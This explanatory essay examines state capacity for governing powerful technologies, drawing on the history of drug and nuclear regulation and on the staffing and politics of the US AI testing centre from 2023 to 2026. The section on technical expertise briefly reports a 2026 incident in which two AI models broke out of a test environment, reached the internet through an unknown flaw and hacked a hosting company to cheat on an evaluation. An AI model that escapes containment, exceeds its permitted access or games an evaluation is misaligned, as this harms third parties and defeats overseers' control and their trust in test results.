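# State capacity and the governance of powerful technologies

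## What is state capacity, and why do powerful technologies test it?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Political scientists use the term to explain why some governments collect the taxes they set, count their people and keep order across their territory, while others with similar laws do not. The term does not describe whether the decisions are wise or whether voters had any say in them, so a dictatorship can have far more capacity than a democracy.

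Laws on medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors or artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on state capacity. Officials have to inspect the plant, read the test results, order a dangerous product off the market and defend that order in court, often against a company that knows the product far better than they do. A government can do this well for one technology and badly for another.

### Two kinds of state power

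Discussions of state capacity often start with a distinction that the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) drew in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and "implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Many past emperors could have a subject near them beheaded at will but had little control beyond the palace. Modern democracies have weak despotic power and strong infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot kill opponents or seize their property, but their tax offices assess income at source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

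The two dimensions, despotic and infrastructural power, give four types of state. Feudal states are weak on both, and imperial states are strong only in despotic power. Authoritarian states, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, tend to be strong on both. Mann called states with low despotic and high infrastructural power bureaucratic, and he placed the capitalist democracies in this group. More despotic power does not give a state more capacity. Mann judged that "despotically weak" Britain mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than either dictatorship did.

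State capacity corresponds to infrastructural power. Mann warned that its growth can also increase a state's power over individuals and minorities. The abstract of *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later discussion of the concept, adds that firms and civic groups can use the same channels to contest what the state does. Mann also remarked that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weak groups but, at least by historical standards, "feeble in relation to dominant groups". This remark matters more for the control of large companies. For example, a state that can tax all wages may still struggle to make a very large firm open its records.

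### Capacity and autonomy

In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) focused on infrastructural power and defined governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. He divided the quality of a bureaucracy into two parts, one of which is capacity, meaning its resources and professional staff. Central banks in developing countries, for instance, were far better run in the early 2000s than before the debt crises of the 1980s, which Fukuyama attributed partly to better-trained officials.

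Autonomy is a public body's freedom to apply its own judgement. Fukuyama was mainly concerned with freedom from politicians, and reasoned that a body has more of it when its instructions are few and general. He thought Amtrak, the American passenger railway, could be profitable and efficient if Congress did not also require it to serve little-used rural routes. A regulator also needs freedom from the firms it oversees.

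Fukuyama drew the relationship between autonomy and performance as an upside-down U. Officials with too little autonomy follow detailed rules and cannot respond to anything the rules left out. Those with too much choose their own goals, as the armed forces of Imperial Germany and Japan did before the two world wars. The best amount depends on capacity, because experts need more discretion than incompetent or corrupt appointees, who need tight rules. If that is right, a legislature takes a risk when it gives a new technology regulator wide discretion before the regulator has staff who can use it.

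Fukuyama offered the curve as a hypothesis and placed countries on it by guesswork. He and Katherine Bersch later tested related ideas with survey data from Brazilian officials, separating autonomy into independence and discretion. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Two Faces of Autonomy*, their results are evidence against setting the same level of autonomy for many agencies at once.

### Why a national score says little about one regulator

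The most thorough attempt to measure state capacity is Hanson and Sigman's *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021). They defined state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state: defence, internal order, the basic infrastructure of an economy, and raising revenue. They looked for three kinds of capacity: extractive (the ability to tax), coercive (the ability to keep order and compel compliance), and administrative (the ability to make policy, deliver services and regulate commerce).

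Hanson and Sigman used a statistical model to estimate underlying state capacity from 21 indicators, covering 1960 to 2015 and up to 163 countries in a given year. Models with two or three dimensions did not reach stable estimates, so the method yields a single combined score. They take this as a sign that the three capacities support one another in practice. The score predicts some mundane outcomes well, such as whether a country returns undeliverable mail. Researchers in an earlier experiment had sent undeliverable letters to 159 countries. With national income held constant, each extra point of capacity was associated with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher.

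The score is of limited use for judging whether a country can regulate a technology, because none of its components concerns that kind of oversight. They include census frequency, tax revenue, military spending and the number of police officers. Fukuyama had suggested that an index might give extra credit to governments able to regulate pharmaceuticals, but this one has no such item. The data are also getting old, and the version that Sweden's Quality of Government Institute downloaded in November 2025 for its *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* page still ended in 2015.

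A newer index would have the same problem, because agencies within one country differ so much. Gingerich (2012), in *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem*, surveyed public employees in 30 agencies in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile, from central banks to road services. Agencies within a country often differed more than the three countries' public sectors did overall. A country's general reputation was also little help in predicting how one of its agencies compared with the equivalent agency in a neighbouring country. Bersch, Praça and Taylor likewise found wide variation among Brazil's federal agencies, and those with many political appointees were the most open to corruption. This evidence is mostly South American, and the gaps may be narrower elsewhere. Still, a country's national score is a poor basis for judging whether it has a competent AI regulator.

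### What a regulator needs

A regulator's capacity can be divided into three parts. Expertise means having people who know enough to judge a product and a company's claims about it. Legal authority is the power to demand information, set conditions and stop an activity. Enforcement is the use of that power against a firm that resists, through inspections, fines and lawsuits. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the legal scholar Edward Parson, gives a similar list: technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Political support matters most in enforcement, when officials must decide whether to take on a powerful company.

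A state can easily have one component without the others. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator may order a company to make an AI system transparent and then be unable to tell whether it has complied. A published AI policy is therefore weak evidence that a state can control the technology. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a policy needs: staff who can test a system before use and monitor it afterwards, suitable technical infrastructure, funding that lasts beyond the strategy's launch, and a way for overlapping regulators to coordinate. The framework compares the written policies of seven countries and the European Union, but does not estimate how successfully they are enforced.

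All three components depend on autonomy and speed. An agency without autonomy can end up using its expertise and legal powers to serve the wrong people. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor the industry it regulates, can happen even in an agency with excellent engineers, especially if they rely on the industry for information. Speed matters because a company may replace a product before the agency reaches a correct decision about it.

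### What makes a technology hard to govern

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has most of the features that cause difficulty. A handful of companies build these models. A model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, images, software or actions. EU law uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Training and running models takes compute, meaning chips and computing time. Developers and governments run structured tests, called evaluations, to find out what a model can do or how it behaves. The public bodies involved include the US Commerce Department's testing centre, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025; the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has no regulatory powers; and the EU AI Office,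 which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

In every regulated industry, firms know much more about their products than the regulator does. How much this information asymmetry hinders regulation depends on what outsiders can measure. Parson observes that most of the great successes in environmental regulation involved risks that travel through known flows of material or energy. A new engine may be a trade secret, but inspectors can sample its exhaust, and "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". AI offers no comparable measurement. Engin and colleagues note that algorithmic systems are often opaque and can produce different outputs from the same input, so an inspection may miss behaviour that appears later.

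Private ownership widens the gap. US private investment in AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, according to figures that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. Companies own the large computing clusters, and public sources rarely give a full inventory of them. A government with its own public compute can support independent testing directly, while one that relies on imported chips and foreign cloud providers has fewer options.

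Wide use raises a different problem, because millions of people can put a general-purpose tool to uses its maker never considered, and they are harder to find than a reactor operator. Monitoring then has to cover the users, and controls on users soon raise questions of personal liberty. Before the current generation of models, Parson listed AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, whose labels each cover so many different activities that a rule aimed at the label is likely to catch harmless cases and miss dangerous ones. Harm also crosses borders, since a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others. Engin and colleagues argue that this problem is often worst for states in the Global South, which have formal authority over systems whose infrastructure they do not control.

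Even a regulator with good access and ample funds faces a timing problem now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar who described it in 1980. Early on, society can still easily change a technology's course, but it knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because people and firms have adapted to the technology and invested in it.

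Collingridge thought control was still possible despite this. Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite the dilemma skip his remedies, which centre on decisions that society can later correct: keep several technical options open, make systems tolerant of error, and prefer many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has developed around a few very large investments, which conflicts with the last piece of advice. Parson adds evidence that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Collingridge saw nuclear power as its clearest example, yet Parson counts civil nuclear power and aviation among the successes of risk control. People knew little about rare accidents, but the risks were concentrated in a limited number of facilities or in highly standardised designs, competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone accepted the need for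 strict precautions. Frontier AI matches only part of that description, because a few firms train the models but their use is scattered and there is no similar agreement about how dangerous they are.

The law professor Gary Marchant described the pacing problem, in an interview for ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant blamed gridlocked legislatures, rigid rulemaking and slow courts, which leave some problems under outdated rules and others under none. A legislature that could act overnight would escape the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's, because it would not yet understand what it was regulating. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing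 Problem*, Marchant favours governing AI through soft law, meaning standards and codes that no government directly enforces, but concedes that it may be only the least bad choice.

Some legal scholars draw the opposite lesson from slow and poorly informed government. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the law should not try to keep up with technology at all, because legislators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good technology-specific rules would require. Dickinson also expects large incumbents to shape whatever rules emerge, and cumbersome procedure to keep those rules in place after they stop making sense. Dickinson cites Marchant's claim that existing agencies "lack the legal authority, expertise, and resources" to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively. Dickinson would rely mostly on contract, fraud, negligence and criminal law,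 which courts adapt case by case.

That argument is serious where the harm is familiar and money can repair it, as when a chatbot defames someone. It is weaker where the harm would be very large or hard to trace, because a court usually acts after the damage and needs a claimant who can show what caused it. General law also requires state capacity, since judges and prosecutors must be able to follow the technical evidence.

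### A rule as a chain of five steps

Suppose a law requires AI companies to report serious safety incidents, and a company conceals one. For the rule to work, the state must first notice the breach. Its staff must then work out from technical records whether the event meets the law's definition of an incident. The regulator must have the power to act, it must choose to act, and its decision must hold up in court. The first two steps depend mainly on expertise, the third on legal authority, and the last two on enforcement.

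If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A state that is fairly good at every step would therefore let about two in three breaches go unpunished. The table shows what happens when one step's success rate drops to 20%, and how much different repairs would then help. The percentages are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance that the chain holds |
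|---|---|
| All five steps at 80% | 33% |
| One step at 20%, four at 80% | 8% |
| Weak step raised from 20% to 30% | 12% |
| One strong step raised from 80% to 90% instead | 9% |
| All four strong steps raised to 100%, weak step still at 20% | 20% |

Adding ten points to the weak step raises the total by half, while adding ten to a strong step raises it by an eighth. Even if every other step were perfect, the total could not exceed the score of the weakest step. A government that passes a new law after every AI scandal may therefore gain little if it mainly lacks people who can understand the evidence. Hiring more engineers will not help much if the regulator has no right to see the company's records.

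The odds also affect how large a fine must be to deter violations. A company that weighs only expected profit will break the rule unless the fine exceeds its gain divided by the chance of paying. At a 33% chance, the fine has to be about three times the gain, and at 8%, about twelve times.

The arithmetic leaves out the cost of improving each step, and the weakest step may be the most expensive to improve. It also makes the strong assumption that the steps succeed or fail independently. The breaches a regulator notices may be the blatant ones, which are easier to understand and prove, so the later steps would succeed more often than their average rates suggest. One shortage can also weaken several steps. An agency with too few engineers will miss breaches and misread some of those it finds, so hiring more engineers could improve both steps.

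## How did states learn to regulate medicines and nuclear power?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can each keep a product out of use until its maker has made a case for its safety. Their histories only partly support the popular explanation that such agencies come from disasters. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it "commonplace" among scholars to say that regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. On this account, a shocking event rouses the public, and the public pushes politicians to act. If regulation arose only in this way, governments could do little about AI until something went badly wrong.

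### The Elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

Federal drug regulation began with chemists. After Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906, Harvey Wiley of the government's Bureau of Chemistry expected his staff to test products and explain any violations to the manufacturers, who would then correct them (Junod 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*). By 1933 the FDA, the bureau's successor, considered the law so outdated that it recommended a complete rewrite. The replacement bill stalled in Congress for five years.

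In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Massengill tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which no law required. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

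According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the FDA assigned nearly all of its field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to the recall. They read thousands of order slips, tracked down the firm's 200 salesmen and recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* credits the recall with saving as many as 4,000 lives. Roughly that many people would have died if the recovered gallons had killed at the same rate as the gallons people drank.

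The state therefore had staff who could trace a dangerous product across the country, but it relied on outsiders to detect the danger. Doctors had reported the deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The state's legal authority was weak. Selling a toxic drug was not a crime, so the FDA seized the product as misbranded, because "elixir" implied alcohol and the liquid contained none. Ballentine writes that the agency would have had no legal power to recover the product if Massengill had called it a "solution".

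The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* describes how this changed the FDA from a policing agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs to one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones. The burden of proof moved only partly to the maker, because a company could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days.

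### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. As a graduate student she had worked in the University of Chicago laboratory that studied the toxicity of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. She also pressed the company about reports of nerve damage in British patients. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

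Thousands of affected children were born abroad, but only a small number in the United States, where Merrell had given doctors millions of tablets for loosely supervised trials. The American success depended on a well-trained official, managers who protected her judgement, and a power to object that Congress had granted 24 years earlier. All of these existed before the scandal, as did the reform bill, because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, at first mainly over prices.

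The thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass amendments to US drug law in October 1962. The amendments required makers to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and they tightened the rules for experiments on people. They also ended approval by default, so a company can no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA has not objected to it.

### Reputation as a source of power

The FDA's influence comes from more than its formal authority. In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2010) argues that the agency's reputation has been the primary source of its power and also one of its ultimate constraints. Carpenter's 2007 draft of the book's introduction describes two sides to this reputation. The public and politicians see the FDA as a scientifically accurate protector of patients, while companies and doctors see it as a police officer they would be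 unwise to cross. Firms therefore change their behaviour before the agency has to use its formal powers, and its reputation grows when it uses those powers successfully. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide greatly strengthened both sides of this reputation.

Carpenter also stresses the difference between power before and after a product reaches the market. Many agencies can fine a company or seize its goods, but few can veto a sale in advance. The veto lets the FDA, which has fewer resources than most agencies, influence clinical research and advertising well beyond the products it reviews. Its power is weaker once a drug is on sale. Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of required studies of approved products were behind schedule.

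The same history can also be read less favorably. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book, describes how officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. An agency that depends on its image as a protector also has a reason to delay approving drugs, because patients harmed by an approved drug are much easier to identify than most of those who died waiting for a good one.

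### What user fees bought

By the 1980s slowness had become the main complaint. *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* (Eglovitch, 2025) quotes the FDA official Andrew Kish, who recalled that applications were overdue and reviews took a long time because "we just didn't have the staff to do the work". Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it promised to act on 90% of applications by a deadline. The first deadlines were 12 months for standard drugs and 6 months for priority drugs, which were those expected to improve significantly on existing treatment.

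Reviews became much faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* puts the median review time at 26.6 months before the 1992 Act and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. The fees account for only part of the improvement, since approval times were already falling. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) estimated that they would have dropped from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002 without the Act. They actually dropped to 14.2, so by this estimate about two-thirds of the improvement was due to the Act.

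Extra staff appear to be the main reason drug reviews became faster. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding mattered much more than its source, which suggests that Congress could have achieved similar speed with tax revenue.

The effect on safety is harder to establish. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, showed that deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, that likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had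 about seven times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and about three times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label. The researchers suspected that officials had cut short the final discussions of labels and risks.

FDA economists disputed this line of work from the start. After they found mistakes in an earlier version, Carpenter published corrected figures in 2008. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that these showed severe safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, against 5% of 226 others. Those percentages amount to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so small errors matter, and Carpenter admitted having missed four or five black-box warnings. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply to the 2012 paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that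 the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had cleaned the data and added plausible confounding variables. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's critics may discount the reply, but its objections are about data that anyone can check.

Even if Carpenter and colleagues are right, their comparison cannot show that medicines as a whole became less safe after 1992, because both groups of drugs they compared were approved under the fee system. It also does not count the patients who gained from earlier access.

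Fees also raise the question of capture, because they paid for 7% of the review programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024, according to Eglovitch. In interviews with the watchdog group POGO, the consumer advocate Michael Carome said that the system had tilted the agency towards industry. David Kessler, the commissioner who helped set it up, thought the FDA was stronger on balance but warned of "subtle biases". Evidence on favouritism towards large firms gives Carome's claim little support. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reviews studies that disagree about whether big companies ever got faster reviews, and one series of studies found that their advantage shrank after fees began. The industry as a whole could still gain influence through the negotiations over fees and deadlines every five years.

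### The Atomic Energy Commission's double duty

Nuclear regulation started from the opposite position, with the state owning the technology. According to *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the US government kept nuclear technology almost exclusively for military use in the 1940s and loosened its control in the 1950s for fear of falling behind. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also produced the country's nuclear weapons, responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from its hazards.

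The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had excellent scientists but often lacked a reason to listen to them when they advised delay. In 1956 its advisory committee of reactor experts found too little evidence that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit would be safe at that site. The commission granted a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from government laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as well as the AEC assumed, and the commission's credibility suffered badly.

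Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave licensing and inspection to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to a separate energy agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Distrust of the AEC had been building for years, and after the 1973 oil embargo politicians also wanted an agency devoted to energy research. Congress made the change without a reactor disaster forcing it to act.

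The NRC inherited most of its staff and habits from the AEC, so the division did not immediately produce a different kind of regulator. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted, although little radiation escaped. Operators in Ohio had made a similar mistake in 1977 without serious damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on effectively. President Carter's commission concluded that some of the AEC's old philosophy of promoting nuclear power survived at the NRC, and that the agency had paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people running it.

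The NRC then required better operator training, redesigned control rooms, and emergency plans for the surrounding area. It also expanded a new programme that stationed its inspectors at plants. The industry set up a body to inspect its members and spread lessons from minor failures.

### Did the NRC stop construction?

Critics say that the NRC overcorrected. They argue that an accident would ruin the agency but an unbuilt plant does it no harm, so each additional safety demand looks reasonable to the official who makes it. Rule changes in the 1970s and 1980s forced companies to redo work on half-built plants while interest accumulated on their loans. President Trump adopted the critics' argument in a May 2025 executive order, in which he blamed the NRC's risk aversion for the collapse in new construction and directed the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.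 Researchers still dispute the effects of similar deadlines for reviewing medicines.

The timing counts against the strong version of the charge. For decades after 1973, American utilities cancelled every new reactor they ordered, and the wave of cancellations began before the Three Mile Island accident. Growth in electricity demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. More recent projects failed or ran late after the NRC had approved them. In early 2012, the NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina. The owners abandoned the Summer project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's reactors started up about seven years late and cost more than twice their original budget.

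Caution at the NRC very probably made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it does not fully explain the halt. A faster regulator alone would not have saved projects that were short of customers or competent builders.

### What each crisis added

| Crisis | What the state already had | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 239 field inspectors and chemists; a stalled reform bill | Makers had to show safety before sale |
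| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Expert reviewers; power to object to unsafe drugs; a pending bill | Proof that drugs work; no sale without approval; stricter human trials |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A separate regulator with licensing power and engineers | Better training, emergency planning and on-site inspection |

In both drug cases, the crisis mainly helped reformers win votes for legal powers they had already drafted. It could not have produced experienced staff at short notice. Three Mile Island changed how an existing regulator used powers it already had. Other large gains in capacity, including reactor licensing in 1954, the division of the AEC and the user fees of 1992, came without a disaster of this kind.

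Disasters also often fail to produce reform. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner in 1937, pointed out that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had already caused deaths and blindness, that cinchophen had killed people by damaging their livers, and that thyroid and radium preparations had poisoned others. None of these cases had advanced the bill. The Elixir may have had more effect because it killed many children within weeks and the cause was obvious.

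The choice of cases is another problem. Scholars study the FDA because it survived and became powerful, but a disaster that changes nothing leaves no such agency to study. Medicines contaminated with the Elixir's solvent killed dozens of children in Haiti in the mid-1990s and in Gambia in 2022, and neither country acquired a regulator of comparable strength. Anyone who looked only at the United States would overestimate how much a disaster can strengthen regulation. A fair test would compare many countries and industries, with and without disasters, and include the cases where nothing changed.

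### Conditions that recur

Drug and nuclear regulators, like aircraft certifiers, require firms to get approval before they can sell a drug or operate a reactor. Missing evidence can hold up approval, so firms have a reason to supply it, and the regulator learns more of what the firm knows. Drug companies pay for the clinical trials, and reactor companies prepare the safety analyses. The state still needs people who can find the gaps in what a firm submits, as Kelsey did without running trials of her own.

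Career staff and steady funding matter for the same reason, and neither is permanent. Drug fees give the FDA a large income, but its authority to collect them expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it (FDA, *PDUFA VIII*). The money also didn't protect the staff from politics. After layoffs and early retirements in 2025, the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Weeks later, it again had an acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). An agency can thus lose in a year some of the expertise it took decades to build.

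Other advantages were specific to medicines or to nuclear power. A company can test a medicine on a few thousand volunteers before millions take it, and doctors provide a second check by deciding who gets it. Nobody can run a trial of reactor meltdowns, so nuclear regulators rely on engineering calculations and close inspection of a few dozen sites. They also began with government scientists who had built the first reactors. Frontier AI developed mostly inside private companies, so a new AI regulator would have to recruit many of its experts from the firms it oversees.

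## How can a government get and keep the technical expertise it needs?

A government that oversees AI needs people for at least four technical jobs: running evaluations, judging a company's argument that its model is safe, writing rules, and investigating incidents. Each job takes different skills and equipment, so a state can staff one well and have nobody for another.

### Four technical jobs

Evaluations need the most equipment. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers need access to it before release, preferably to a version without the usual refusals, and enough compute to let it try many times. They also need the skill to get the model's best performance, since a clumsy test can make a dangerous model look harmless. AI companies compete for the same engineers. Tests that involve weapons or the government's own software may also require a security clearance.

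Judging a safety argument takes little compute. The company submits a long document that combines test results with claims about its safeguards, and the reviewer looks for gaps, much as Frances Kelsey did when she reviewed thalidomide. The reviewer also has to see the internal evidence behind the document. The people most likely to spot a gap have often built such systems, so hiring them costs as much as hiring testers, but they need security clearance only if the argument relies on secret results.

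A government paying ordinary salaries can most easily hire for rule-writing, where lawyers and economists do much of the work. They need a few engineers to tell them whether a definition will still make sense after the next model comes out. They also need to know how companies train and release models, but they seldom need security clearances or much computing power.

Investigators of AI incidents have to move fast. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. An outside investigator would want logs from both companies before anyone deleted them, access to the models, and enough compute to repeat the episode. Some of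 the team would need security clearance in advance, in case the evidence pointed to a foreign government or a classified system.

### Pay, hiring rules and secure computers

Federal pay in the United States is far below what AI companies offer. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, the 2025 pay limit was $195,200 for most federal staff and $250,600 for a small group of senior posts. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies was above $500,000. Bonuses cannot normally lift an official's total pay past the higher limit. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies, which could cost some of them more than the lost salary.

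Slow hiring makes this worse. Rules meant to prevent favouritism require agencies to rank candidates in rigid ways. But agencies can skip most of these steps for technical AI jobs until 2028, and the institute considers attracting suitable candidates the harder problem.

Governments can attract some experts. In mid-2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI, the American AI testing centre, as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But the centre had only 20 to 30 full-time employees by the America First Policy Institute's count, so it could lose much of its expertise if a few people left.

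Secret work also requires secure computers, and the government has few of them. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's classified networks. At the time, companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. A government can therefore have testers with the right clearance but no adequate computers for them to use.

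### The American centre from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. But Congress had not put the institute into law, so the next president was free to reshape it.

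President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The institute's first director left within weeks, and NIST soon dismissed dozens of recent hires. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission focused on national security, foreign models and agreements with industry. The White House's AI Action Plan then gave it 15 more tasks, by the America First Policy Institute's count. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre was expected to turn from safety to acceleration but kept testing models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

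In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Under his successor, Chris Fall, the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and the government renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

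CAISI lost influence in June. A new executive order created voluntary, classified testing of the most advanced models for cybersecurity risks, but the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order assigned the work to three other bodies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Treasury and the National Security Agency. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role. CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the Treasury had expertise in bank security but not in AI risks in general. Transformer reported that the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month, and that its tests seemed to have little effect on the decision to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models.

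Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in November.

By October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there because of what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the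 US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain prominence and money by moving closer to the president. Both may be right. When the centre was further from the president, its tests had little effect on the June decision, but staff who report to the White House may find it harder to deliver unwelcome results.

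### The case for secrecy

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. Security is a good reason to keep some results secret, and it is the obvious rationale for the classified testing in the June order. A model that can find software flaws helps a bank or hospital repair them, but it can also help an attacker freeze payments or shut the hospital down. Attackers might learn from a detailed test report which flaws to look for before anyone has fixed them. Results on biological weapons could reveal which steps the government considers difficult. Companies may also share more with testers who can keep a trade secret.

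These reasons justify withholding methods and details, sometimes for years. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the fact that the centre tested a model, or a general account of how well the model's safeguards held up. The America First Policy Institute suggests a quarterly report on AI competition with a classified annex, which would go to senior officials and congressional committees. A similar format would suit safety tests, with the main text made public.

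Keeping its work unpublished also hurts the centre itself. Carpenter found that the FDA built its power on a public reputation for good scientific judgement, and CAISSI cannot easily build such a reputation with work that nobody outside government sees.

### How Britain and the EU compare

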